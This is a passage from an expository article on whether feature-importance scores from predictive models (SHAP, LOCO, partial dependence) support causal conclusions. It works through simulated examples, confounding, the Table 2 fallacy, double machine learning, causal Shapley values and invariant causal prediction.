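Even an analyst who knows every cause has to choose a scale for measuring how much each one contributes. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) considers an event that needs two conditions at once, such as a fire that needs both a gas leak and a spark. One condition has a probability of one in a billion and the other of one in ten, so the event has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Bringing about the rare condition raises this to 10⁻¹. Measured by the change in probability, the rare condition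 contributes about 10% of the increase needed to make the event certain. A Shapley-based score gives 55%. A logarithmic scale gives 90%, because the rare condition accounts for nine of the ten factors of ten between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. The paper argues for the logarithmic scale on the grounds that a much rarer factor deserves more attention. This is reasonable for explaining accidents, but a different purpose could justify a different scale.

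### A ranking of reasons to renew

The SHAP software's documentation includes a warning about causal readings, written with Scott Lundberg, one of the method's inventors. In that warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 subscribers who decide whether to renew a product. A boosted tree model predicts renewal from eight features. The three most important by SHAP value are the discount offered, advertising spending on the customer and the number of bugs the customer reported.

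| Feature | Relation to renewal in the model | True effect | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Salespeople give larger discounts to customers with less need of the product |
| Ad spending | Positive | None | Spending follows product use and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product more are more likely to report bugs |

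A company that used the top three features to choose its actions would therefore be misled by all three. It might cut discounts that slightly help and spend more on advertising that does nothing.

The effects can be calculated from the published code. For a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% increases that chance to only about 54%, if everything else stays the same. Increasing the customer's need for the product by one standard deviation would raise that chance to about 78%, but need is not among the recorded features. The discount ranks high largely because it is related to this unrecorded cause.

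The error about advertising has a different source, because the data include both product use and recent upgrades, the two variables that determine ad spending. The model could have used them directly, but the learner favors simple models, and ad spending summarizes both variables in one number. Using ad spending is efficient for prediction, but it assigns the importance of the two causes to a feature that has no effect.

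Dillon and colleagues note that the mistake about advertising is also harder to catch. The positive relation for bug reports would prompt questions, because nobody would add bugs to a product to keep its customers. The claim that advertising increases renewals looks sensible, so a company might discover the mistake only after spending money on advertising.

The model did better on the local economy. It captured the economy's positive effect well because the economy was unrelated to the other features and to the unrecorded causes. It underestimated the effect of sales calls, which work partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. Interactions were also in the model, so much of the effect of sales calls was attributed to them, as much of the effect of smoking was attributed to blood pressure.

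Dillon and colleagues designed the example to go wrong, so it doesn't show how often real rankings do. But the conditions it assumes, such as salespeople offering discounts to reluctant customers, are ordinary.

### The Table 2 fallacy

A regression with a few coefficients is much easier to inspect than a boosted tree model, but inspecting it does not reveal causes either. Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list the adjusted coefficients of a regression in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of interpreting all the coefficients in the second table as the same kind of effect.

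In their example, researchers want to know how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke. Age and smoking are confounders because they affect both HIV infection and stroke risk, so the regression includes all three variables. If no confounders are missing, the coefficient for HIV represents its total effect on stroke risk. The coefficient for smoking represents only its direct effect, with HIV status held fixed. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects of age that pass through smoking or HIV.

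Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable U that affects smoking and stroke. A linear version of their example shows what happens:

smoking = 0.5·age + U + noise

HIV = 0.4·smoking + 0.4·age + noise

stroke risk = HIV + smoking + age + U + noise

For simplicity, we treat every variable as a quantity and set the variance of U and each noise term to 1. Smoking has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.4 through HIV.

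| Variable | Total effect | Direct effect | Coefficient without U |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smoking | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Age | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because U affects HIV only through smoking, which the regression includes. But the coefficient for smoking includes part of the effect of U. The coefficient for age is too low because smoking is a collider between age and U, so among people who smoke equally, the older ones tend to have lower U. Sorting the variables by coefficient puts smoking first and age last, although age has the largest total effect.

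*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single regression generally cannot fix this, because it applies one set of controls to every variable. The model has to include smoking to estimate the effect of HIV, but it has to leave out HIV to estimate the total effect of smoking. Carriero and colleagues say that typically at most one variable in a model meets the conditions for a causal interpretation.

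The errors in real tables may be moderate. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* used records of 2,963,888 births in California to study how preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, affects preterm birth. The estimate for a previous preterm birth rose by 10% when the researchers calculated it as a total effect. The risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% when they adjusted for drug abuse, a confounder missing from the first model. The estimate for the mother's education barely changed. The size of the error thus varied by row, and readers could not have told from the original table which rows were reliable.

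Arnold and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally not try to rank the contributions of predictors, because the size and sign of each coefficient depend on which other predictors are in the model. They allow that a ranking could be useful in a few cases. Their advice is sound for causal questions but too strict for predictive ones. For example, a clinic that wants to know which measurement it can drop can reasonably use a ranking whose scores depend on the other features.

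### Causes of the prediction

A score can support a causal conclusion about the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into a program. The entered values cause the program's output, because anyone with access can change an entry and see the output change. This is true whatever the causal relations in the world are, even if the outcome causes the features.

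Setting one entry leaves the others as they were. The average output after setting the inputs in a group S is therefore

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_−S)]

where the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. This is the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee offered it as a simplification, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right quantity in its own right.

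They support this with a program that returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gives x2 a value of plus or minus 0.25, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The other version gives x2 a value of 0, which is correct, since changing x2 never changes the output. Predictions for impossible cases are also less of an objection here, because an auditor can enter a pregnant man into a program and learn how the program responds.

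In the kidney simulation, changing the insulin entry from yes to no would generally lower the predicted risk. That is a true causal statement about the software, but the change would not affect the patient's kidneys. Carriero and colleagues warn that advice based on such changes can be useless or harmful. Janzing and colleagues state that the outcome they analyze is the system's output, not a property of the external world.

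Some uses of importance scores concern only the model's output. An auditor can investigate whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex without knowing what causes people to default on loans. The same kind of score becomes misleading when a doctor uses it to decide what to change about a patient.

### More data and better accuracy

Breiman's principle about accuracy does not extend to causes. As the data grow and the learner improves, a model's predictions approach E[Y | X = x], the average outcome when the values x are observed. The effect of an intervention depends on E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome when someone sets those values. When the two averages differ, a better estimate of the first may not reduce the error about the second.

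Three simple mechanisms make this concrete. All the variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise terms are independent.

| Mechanism | Equations | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y = 0.6·X + 0.8·noise | 0.6 |
| Y causes X | X = 0.6·Y + 0.8·noise | 0 |
| Z causes both | X = 0.77·Z + 0.63·noise, Y = 0.77·Z + 0.63·other noise | 0 |

In each case X and Y have a correlation of 0.6 and the same joint distribution, so the best prediction of Y is always 0.6·x and the permutation importance of X is always 0.72. Any set of records of X and Y is equally likely under all three mechanisms, so even an analyst with a billion records and a perfect model could not tell the mechanisms apart. Martin and Haufe also write that observations alone don't generally reveal causal information. The exceptions, such as linear relations with noise that isn't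 normally distributed, depend on assumptions beyond the data.

High accuracy doesn't show that confounding is absent. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a tutorial in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 people. A college degree adds 2 to the hourly wage, and ability increases both wages and the chance of getting a degree. A linear regression that includes ability explains 97.5% of the variance in wages on test data and recovers the correct effects. Without ability, it still explains 96.8% but exaggerates the effect of a degree. The simulation's equations imply a coefficient of about 3 instead of 2. Simulating a million people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be near 3.

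A change that makes a model more accurate can also make its ranking a worse guide to causes. In the example with the cause A and the marker E, adding E more than doubled the variance explained but reduced the score of A, the only cause, from 0.36 to 0.02. An analyst who chose the more accurate model would choose the one that gives the cause almost no importance.

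## Assumptions and designs that allow a causal reading

To infer a causal effect from an association, an analyst needs information beyond a single table of features and outcomes. This information can come from an experiment, from knowledge of which variables affect which others, or from data collected under several conditions. Experiments rely least on untested assumptions, so this section covers them first.

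### Randomizing the feature

In the example with 1,000 people, 30% of those who took insulin developed kidney disease, compared with about 6% of the others, even though insulin had no effect. Suppose an experimenter gives insulin to 500 of the 1,000, chosen at random. On average, each half then contains 100 people with diabetes, of whom 30 develop kidney disease, and 400 without diabetes, of whom 20 do. The average rate is therefore 10% in both halves, and the difference disappears.

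Raskutti and colleagues state this as a lemma. Let Yˣ be the outcome a case would have if someone set the feature to x. They make three assumptions:

- The feature's value is independent of every Yˣ, which random assignment guarantees.
- A case whose feature has the value x shows the outcome Yˣ.
- Every value of interest has a chance of being assigned.

It follows that

P(Y | X = x) = P(Yˣ | X = x) = P(Yˣ) = P(Y | do(X = x))

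The first step uses the second assumption, and the next step uses the first. The feature is therefore associated with the outcome exactly when setting it changes the outcome's distribution. The marginal and causal null hypotheses are then the same, so the simple shuffle test of a correlation also tests for a causal effect.

The experimenter controls the first and third assumptions, and can compare the groups on anything recorded before assignment. The experimenter has to take the second partly on trust. It fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome, as with a vaccine, or if people don't take the treatment they were assigned.

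Randomization does not extend this protection to the conditional null. If a randomized feature X sets M, and M alone sets Y, then X causes Y but does not improve the prediction once M is in the model, so its LOCO score is zero. Besides X, an analyst of an experiment should therefore include only features measured before the assignment. The lemma also does not cover effects in individual cases. When coin tosses set both corridor switches, the light is on half the time whether one switch is forced up or down, so that switch satisfies the causal null even though every flip changes the light.

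### Knocking down genes

The choice of null hypothesis still matters in experiments that knock down one gene at a time and record the activity of the others. Raskutti and colleagues use such experiments to show how researchers with the same data can disagree about what a model has learned.

The usual analysis compares the activity of gene j in cells where gene g was knocked down with its activity in untreated cells. If cells are randomly assigned, a difference shows that the procedure affects gene j. But the procedure can disturb a cell whichever gene it targets, so a model may distinguish treated from untreated cells without predicting anything specific to gene g. Comparing the knockdown of g with knockdowns of other genes helps to separate the effects of knocking down g from the general effects of the procedure.

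Knocking down g may also affect gene j through other genes. Raskutti and colleagues therefore define a stricter null hypothesis, under which knocking down g does not change the distribution of gene j among cells with the same activity in all the other genes. They consider this null closer to the aims of drug development, but that depends on the drug, because a drug can also lower gene j's activity through an intermediate gene.

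They also write that comparing cells with the same activity in the other genes removes confounding. It can in fact introduce some, because the experimenter randomized the knockdown and not the other genes. Suppose an unrecorded state U of the cell, such as its stage of growth, affects both gene j and another gene m:

m = g + U, j = U + noise

Gene g has no effect on gene j. But among cells with the same m, those with g lower by 1 must have U higher by 1, so their gene j is also higher by 1 on average. The stricter null is therefore false in these data even without a direct effect. Testing for a direct effect requires assuming something about hidden causes, which the experiment was meant to avoid.

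### Adjusting for known confounders

Without an experiment, an analyst can compare cases that have the same values of the confounders. Let Z be a set of features that X does not affect and that accounts for every common cause of X and Y. For any variables,

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | do(X = x), Z = z] × P(Z = z | do(X = x))

Setting X doesn't change Z, so the last factor is P(Z = z). Among cases with the same Z, only the effect of X connects X to Y, so it makes no difference whether someone set X or merely observed it. This gives the back-door adjustment formula, which Judea Pearl published in 1993:

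E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

Suppose 160 of the 200 people with diabetes and 40 of the 800 others take insulin. The disease rate is 50/200 = 25% among those who take it and 50/800 = 6.25% among the rest. Adjusting for diabetes gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% with or without insulin, which correctly shows that insulin has no effect on the disease. The formula fails in the earlier version of the example because it needs the disease rate among people who take insulin but don't have diabetes, and the data include no such people.

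Pearl's back-door criterion specifies which sets Z are valid. A path is any sequence of arrows linking X and Y, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path starts with an arrow into X. Z must contain no effect of X and must block every back-door path. Z blocks a path if Z contains a variable that is on the path but is not a collider there, or if the path has a collider and neither that collider nor any of its effects is in Z.

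Controlling for a confounder can therefore open a new path. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an example in which X4 is a common cause of X1 and Y, and is also a collider on the path

X1 ← X3 → X4 ← X5 → Y

Adjusting for X4 alone removes its own confounding but connects X3 with X5. The analyst also has to adjust for one of those two.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

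The average prediction that a partial dependence plot shows for feature j is

PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_−j)]

Janzing and colleagues showed that a partial dependence plot always gives the effect of an input on the model's output. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the plot's formula is the back-door formula with all the other features as Z. If the model is close to E[Y | X] and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion, the plot also shows the feature's average effect on the actual outcome.

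Zhao and Hastie applied this to the Boston house values, using air pollution as the feature. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. With random forests and two other tree-based learners, predicted prices barely changed until the pollution concentration reached about 0.67, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. The first assumption is also debatable, because pollution may influence who moves into an area, and the share of poorer residents is one of the other features.

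The distance to Boston's employment centers does not qualify, because it probably affects crime and other features in the model. Zhao and Hastie consider it unlikely that any of the other features affects location, so they estimate the total effect from the raw relation between distance and price, in which houses farther out cost more. But with the other features held fixed, the forest predicted higher values for houses very close to the centers, which is an estimate of the direct effect. A ranking by partial dependence would compare this direct effect with the total effect of pollution, repeating the Table 2 fallacy with a more flexible model. The method therefore permits a causal reading of only one feature at a time, and each reading requires its own argument.

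The order of events can help justify a causal reading. In data on 39,797 online news articles with 58 features, Zhao and Hastie studied the emotional tone of the title because editors usually settle it late, so it can hardly affect the other features. Articles with more extreme titles had up to 30% more shares, but the partial dependence plot showed an increase of at most 10% due to tone.

An analyst can check how well the model predicts, whether different learners give similar curves, and whether the data contain the combinations of values that the plot averages over. In one of Zhao and Hastie's examples, the learners disagreed about whether a car's acceleration raises or lowers its fuel use. The causal diagram, however, comes from subject knowledge, and Zhao and Hastie call the diagrams in their examples subjective judgments.

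Some tools describe the confounding that remains after partial adjustment. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias of a set of features as the difference in outcome between treated and untreated cases that match on the set, minus the effect found by adjusting for all the features. It then uses Shapley values to divide the bias of the unadjusted comparison among the features. In the insulin example, it attributes the whole bias of 18.75 percentage points to diabetes. The method assumes that the full set of features is sufficient, so it can't reveal a missing confounder. A bias of zero also doesn't show that a smaller set is sufficient, because the effects of omitted confounders can cancel. If one raises the estimate by 5 points and another lowers it by 5, the estimate is correct without adjusting for either, but adjusting for only one makes it wrong.

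### Double machine learning

A model trained only to predict may give a confounder's credit to the feature it confounds, as the boosted trees did with ad spending in the simulated subscription data. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, guards against this. Dillon and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature X from the confounders Z, and keep its errors.
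2. Train a model to predict the outcome Y from Z, and keep its errors.
3. Regress the errors for Y on the errors for X.

The slope in the last step estimates the average effect of raising X by 1. For example, let

X = Z + noise, Y = 0.5·X + 2·Z + other noise

where Z and both noise terms have variance 1. A regression of Y on X alone has a slope of 3/2 = 1.5. After the first two steps, the error for X is its own noise, and the error for Y is half that noise plus the other noise, so the slope is the correct 0.5.

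Double machine learning and the generalised covariance measure both use the errors from two models, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the feature of interest, each from the remaining features. The generalised covariance measure multiplies these errors to test for conditional association, while double machine learning uses them to estimate the size of an effect. In both methods, modest mistakes in the two models largely cancel. Both can miss a feature that has opposite effects in different groups, because its average slope can be zero.

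Dillon and colleagues returned to the subscription data with this method.

| Feature | What distorts its apparent effect on renewal | What double machine learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ad spending | Product use and recent upgrades, both recorded | Correct the error |
| Discount | Need for the product, not recorded | Nothing: it still gives a large negative effect |
| Bugs reported | Need and bugs encountered, neither recorded | Nothing, for the same reason |
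| Sales calls | Part of the effect passes through interactions | Give the total effect only if the analyst leaves interactions out |
| Economy | Nothing | The ordinary model was already right |

For ad spending, the p-value was 0.85, consistent with the true effect of zero. But such a result can be weak evidence of no effect, because the method uses only the part of a feature's variation that the confounders don't predict. In the published code, this part of ad spending has a standard deviation of only about 0.014. With perfect models in the first two steps and 10,000 customers, the standard error would be about 30 percentage points of renewal probability per unit of spending, so the test could miss a fairly large effect.

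Analysts can measure how much unpredicted variation is left and how accurate the two models are, but they can't tell from these data whether a variable such as need for the product is missing. The company could not have seen from the output for the discount that the estimate had the wrong sign.

When it is unclear whether to control for a feature, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to do so, because controlling for a feature tends to hide effects, while leaving out a confounder tends to produce false ones. This rule doesn't hold for colliders. In the breakfast example, controlling for glucose makes carbohydrate intake and diabetes appear related when they are not.

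If an important confounder is missing, Dillon and colleagues recommend looking for some randomness in how the feature got its value. A company could email a random group of customers to encourage them to try a product feature, then use the email to estimate how trying it affects renewal. Or it could compare customers just above and just below a revenue cutoff for special treatment. These designs need their own assumptions, for example that the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the product feature.

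### Causal graphs inside Shapley values

Other researchers put causal knowledge into the importance score itself. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the ordinary Shapley weights with

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they intervene on the real features rather than on a program's inputs, so the features outside S change if those in S affect them. A feature can then be credited with an effect that passes through another feature.

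*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a different change, which keeps averages over observed cases but gives weight only to feature orders that fit the known causal order. Putting causes first favors distant causes, while putting effects first favors immediate ones. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this works with very little knowledge of the causal order. An analyst who knows only that one feature precedes the rest can put it first and average over all orders of the others.

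Suppose a bicycle-rental model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the year's average temperature and ignores the season. On one winter day, the temperature is 2 degrees below that average, whereas 10 below is normal for winter. The prediction is 200 rentals below average. SHAP with features treated as independent attributes all −200 to temperature. The causal version attributes −500 to the season and +300 to temperature, because the day is warm for winter. The asymmetric version, with the season first, attributes −1,000 to the season and +800 to temperature.

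The credit for the ignored feature depends on how it is related to the other one. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce the same data. With the numbers above, the ignored feature gets:

| Relation between the ignored feature and the used one | SHAP from observed averages | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored one affects the used one | −500 | −1,000 | −500 |
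| The used one affects the ignored one | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | −500 | −500 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | −500 | −500 | −500 |

Only the causal version gives the ignored feature no credit in both cases where changing it would not change the prediction. The asymmetric version can also change abruptly. For a model that perfectly predicts the corridor light, each switch gets plus or minus 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first switch to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and plus or minus 0.5, while the causal values stay the same.

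Heskes and colleagues tested these versions on the real bicycle records with a boosted tree model. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012 and 6,241 for December 3, 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. SHAP values that treat the features as independent were similar for the two days and attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric values attributed most of each prediction to the season, and the causal values divided it between season and temperature.

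Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, apply the same idea to plots. In their example, parental income P raises school funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

Raising income (P) from 0.5 to 1 increases the average salary by 1, but would lower it by 0.75 if funding were held fixed. Partial dependence plots show only the direct part of the model's response, with funding held fixed. Other plots can let funding change as well, according to a causal model that the analyst supplies. A random forest trained on these data got even the direct part wrong, because it predicted higher salaries for higher incomes at the same funding. Adding a causal graph doesn't correct this kind of error.

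All these methods explain a model's prediction. In the kidney simulation, they would give smoking credit for its effect through blood pressure, but the model would still rely on insulin as a sign of diabetes. So even with a correct graph of the recorded features, insulin's score wouldn't measure its effect on the kidneys. The cc-Shapley values described earlier use a graph that includes the outcome, but they also require that there are no hidden common causes.

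A causal Shapley value of zero is also ambiguous. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero if setting it never changes the average prediction, regardless of which other features are set. But a feature can also score zero when setting it does change the average prediction, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. They found no study of how often this happens.

The analyst has to supply the causal graph. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the analyst specifies a partial causal order, grouping features whose order is unknown. For the causal version, the analyst also specifies whether hidden common causes affect each group. Data can contradict some of these assumptions, for example by showing an association that the graph rules out, but they often can't determine the direction of an arrow.

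Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, computed causal Shapley values for infection rates in US counties. They called the choice of causal order for the groups of features "quite subjective" and tried 20 different orders. The scores of the top three features (the share of non-white residents, population density and commuting time) changed little, while those of less important features varied widely. They take this as a sign of robustness. The top of the ranking hardly depends on the assumed order, which also means that the causal knowledge contributed little to it. Reordering the groups can't show whether an unrecorded feature of these counties, such as the kind of work people did, confounds the effects of all three.

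### Finding direct causes from conditional associations

An analyst who can't draw a graph may try to learn part of it from the data, using two general assumptions. The Markov assumption is that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything it doesn't affect. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. The corridor light violates faithfulness, because each switch affects the light but is independent of it.

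If both assumptions hold and every common cause is recorded, the features with a conditional association are exactly

- the outcome's direct causes
- its direct effects
- the other direct causes of those effects

Together they form the outcome's Markov blanket. In the earlier examples, the blanket of diabetes contains body mass index, a direct cause; glucose, a direct effect; and carbohydrate intake, another cause of glucose. With enough data and accurate models, LOCO would pick out all three, but its scores don't show which role each variable has.

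If none of the features follows the outcome, only the direct causes remain. This suggests dropping every feature that was measured after the outcome arose or that the outcome may have affected. However, whether a cause is direct depends on which features are recorded. For example, smoking is a direct cause of kidney disease in data without blood pressure, but becomes an indirect cause when blood pressure is added.

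In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) score a yes-or-no feature by the average change in the prediction when that feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. Their theorem states that, under the conditions above and with a perfectly accurate model, the score is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause. They regard the time order as fairly easy to establish. For example, biologists know that gene activity comes before the protein it produces, even when they don't know how the genes affect each other.

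A nonzero score implies a direct cause under these conditions, but a zero score doesn't rule one out. Suppose patients form two equal groups. In the first, a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, and 80% of patients get it. In the second, it lowers the rate from 40% to 20%, and 20% get it. The average change is zero, although the treatment is a direct cause and the data satisfy both assumptions. Conditional permutation importance would be nonzero, because the two changes don't cancel in squared error.

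Hidden causes weaken the conclusion further. Suppose diabetes damages the kidneys, and the data record glucose and carbohydrate intake but not diabetes. Glucose then has a nonzero score because it indicates diabetes. Carbohydrate intake also has a nonzero score because accounting for it makes glucose a better indicator of diabetes. Cheng and colleagues propose dropping features that are independent of the outcome on their own, which would remove carbohydrate intake here. This check fails if carbohydrates also affect the kidneys through a recorded feature such as body weight. Carbohydrate intake would then be associated with kidney damage both on its own and given the other features, without being a direct cause.

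Some causal discovery algorithms allow for hidden common causes. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) use them in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* to find which features cause a model's predictions, which is a different question from which features cause the outcome. UNIVERSE also allows for hidden variables, but it bounds a feature's predictive importance.

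### MinShap

MinShap, a feature's smallest contribution to any set of the other features, targets the same direct causes. It requires that a feature which adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition from faithfulness and the assumption that the outcome affects no feature.

Their proof overlooks colliders among the features. In the graph

X1 → X2 ← X3 → Y

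X1 does not help predict Y on its own, but it does once X2 is known. MinShap still matches the conditional null if every common cause is recorded. With X3 in the data, X1 adds nothing to X2 and X3 together, so both its smallest contribution and its conditional association are zero. If X3 is hidden, X1 has a conditional association with Y but a MinShap score of zero, and zero is the better answer about causes. X2 still scores above zero because it is a proxy for X3.

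In practice, MinShap samples random orders of the features. At the 5% level, it selects a feature if the smallest estimated contribution exceeds about 2.45 standard errors. The sample must include an order in which an irrelevant feature comes after all the relevant ones it resembles. With eight such features, this happens in one order out of nine, so 50 random orders have a 99.7% chance of including at least one. Sampling more orders reduces false selections but also makes real causes harder to select.

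Zheng and Raskutti simulated 3,000 cases with 20 features, 100 times for each of four kinds of outcome. MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO, which selected too many, and the generalised covariance measure, which selected too few. When they repeated LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept only the features it selected often, it did about as well as MinShap in three of the four settings but took much longer. In these simulations, the features came before the outcome and there was no hidden common cause, so the results are evidence that MinShap finds conditional associations, while a causal reading still depends on the assumptions.

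### Causes that predict in every environment

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or experiments. It assumes that the environments can change the features in any way but do not change the mechanism that produces the outcome, so the outcome has the same distribution given its direct causes in every environment. The analyst tests every set of features for this property and keeps only the features that belong to all the sets that pass.

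At the 5% level, the true set of direct causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, any feature that belongs to every passing set must be a direct cause. The probability that the method returns any false cause is therefore at most 5%.

In an earlier example, a marker E pushed the only cause A far down the ranking:

Y = 0.6·A + noise, E = Y + measurement error

Suppose a second hospital has a less precise laboratory, so the error variance is 1 instead of 0.25, and more varied patients, so the variance of A is 2 instead of 1. The slopes for predicting Y in the two hospitals are as follows.

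| Features used | First hospital | Second hospital | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| E | 0.80 | 0.58 | No |
| E, with A also in the model | 0.72 | 0.39 | No |

The empty set fails too, because the variance of Y rises from 1 to 1.36 between the first hospital and the second. Only A remains, although E alone explains more of the variance in Y than A does in both hospitals (80% against 36% in the first, and 58% against 53% in the second).

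If A had varied equally in the two hospitals, Y would have had the same distribution in both, so the empty set would have passed and the method would have reported no causes. The method often misses real causes when the environments differ too little. Analysts can see how much the features vary between environments, but they need other evidence that the outcome's mechanism stayed the same. Two hospitals that diagnose the disease by different rules would violate that assumption.

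## Rankings as a source of hypotheses in published research

Most researchers who publish a feature ranking have neither an experiment nor a causal diagram. They often defend the ranking by saying that it only suggests hypotheses for later studies to test. This defense implies that nobody will act on the ranking before those tests, but authors can contradict that in their own discussion sections. It also assumes that highly ranked features are better candidates for testing than features chosen in some simpler way, an assumption that needs evidence.

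### Four steps from a question to an inference

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) defend a stronger position in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that a predictive model can support conclusions about the world even if its individual parts mean nothing. A single weight in a neural network rarely corresponds to anything outside the network, but the network as a whole approximates a known quantity. If the network is trained to minimize squared error, that quantity is the average outcome for given feature values.

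They illustrate this with a data set of students' grades in Portuguese and mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 20, and 30 other features. Their procedure has four steps:

1. State the question as a quantity to estimate, called an estimand. "How do math grades relate to language grades?" becomes E[Y | X_p], the average math grade Y among students with Portuguese grade X_p.
2. Show how a perfect model would yield this quantity. Here, the analyst would average its predictions over all students with the same Portuguese grade.
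3. Do the same with the fitted model and real data.
4. Measure the uncertainty that comes from the limited data and from the model's own errors.

The network's mean squared error was 8.9, compared with 12.4 for a linear regression on all the features. Average math grades changed with Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17, and the confidence intervals were narrow in that range. Outside it they were wide, mostly because of model error, which an analyst would have missed by treating the fitted network as exact.

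The same steps apply to importance. To find out whether the Portuguese grade carries information about math that the other features don't, they computed its conditional permutation importance. The 90% interval excluded zero, so they rejected the conditional null. This result should be treated with some caution, because the usual standard errors can be unreliable when the true importance is zero.

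Many published studies skip the first step and rank features by mean absolute SHAP values, which describe the model's predictions, not the disease. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from learning about the world, and blame many disputes about importance methods on confusing the two. They say their procedure supports no causal conclusions without further assumptions.

They concede that using a model may be unnecessary. In their example, an analyst could average the actual math grades of students with each Portuguese grade. They write that early comparisons suggest methods designed to estimate a quantity directly may be better for feature importance. A predictive model is most useful for inference when somebody has already built it for another purpose, so that further insights take little extra work. This supports using such models to explore more than it supports using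 them to confirm findings.

### Explanations as starting points

Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, reaches a similar view from philosophy. He adopts an account in which explaining something means naming its causes and saying what would have happened had they been different. Researchers can now extract small sets of equations from some neural networks as candidate explanations of the world. Buijsman expects these equations to often be wrong if adopted directly, because they describe dependencies inside the model. He therefore treats them as starting points that researchers must refine through interventions.

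One of Buijsman's examples is a model from 2015 that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without. Hospitals had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, but asthma led to the extra care, so the care is a mediator. The lower risk may therefore have been a real effect of asthma under the hospitals' practice, but it would not justify sending these patients home.

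This odd association was useful as a source of hypotheses. It raises the question of what hospitals did differently for patients with asthma, and the answer is a treatment that probably saves lives. But people who knew how the hospitals worked had to supply that answer.

### Two clinical rankings and their caveats

In *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used records of 829 patients to predict whether a bacterial liver abscess would return. The three features that ranked highest by SHAP value, which they call "the most influential predictors", were procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), a score for organ dysfunction, and type 2 diabetes. They caution that the results show "statistical associations" and not "definitive causal relationships".

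The same discussion section gives a causal mechanism for nearly every feature. For example, it states that diabetes and cancer "indirectly increase the recurrence risk by impairing the immune function." These mechanisms may well be real, but the evidence for them comes from earlier research, not from the ranking.

The recommendations are more consistent with the caveat. Zhang and colleagues advise closer follow-up and guideline-based treatment for patients the model identifies as high risk. They don't suggest lowering procalcitonin. The study did not test whether closer follow-up prevents recurrences, which is a separate causal question.

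One of their examples of high risk is a procalcitonin level above 2.0, the point where the SHAP values began to rise quickly. But among patients whose abscess did not return, the median level was 2.55 in the training data and higher in both test sets. Used alone, this threshold would label more than half of these patients high-risk.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment. They describe the woman's age and embryo quality as the dominant predictors. They warn that a high SHAP importance "should not be read as evidence that modifying that variable would causally change" the chance of a live birth.

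Their recommendations largely keep to it. They propose using the model to counsel patients and prioritizing collection of its eight features, both of which are predictive uses. Some of their wording is looser, such as the claim that age "exerted a greater impact on patient-specific outcome variability".

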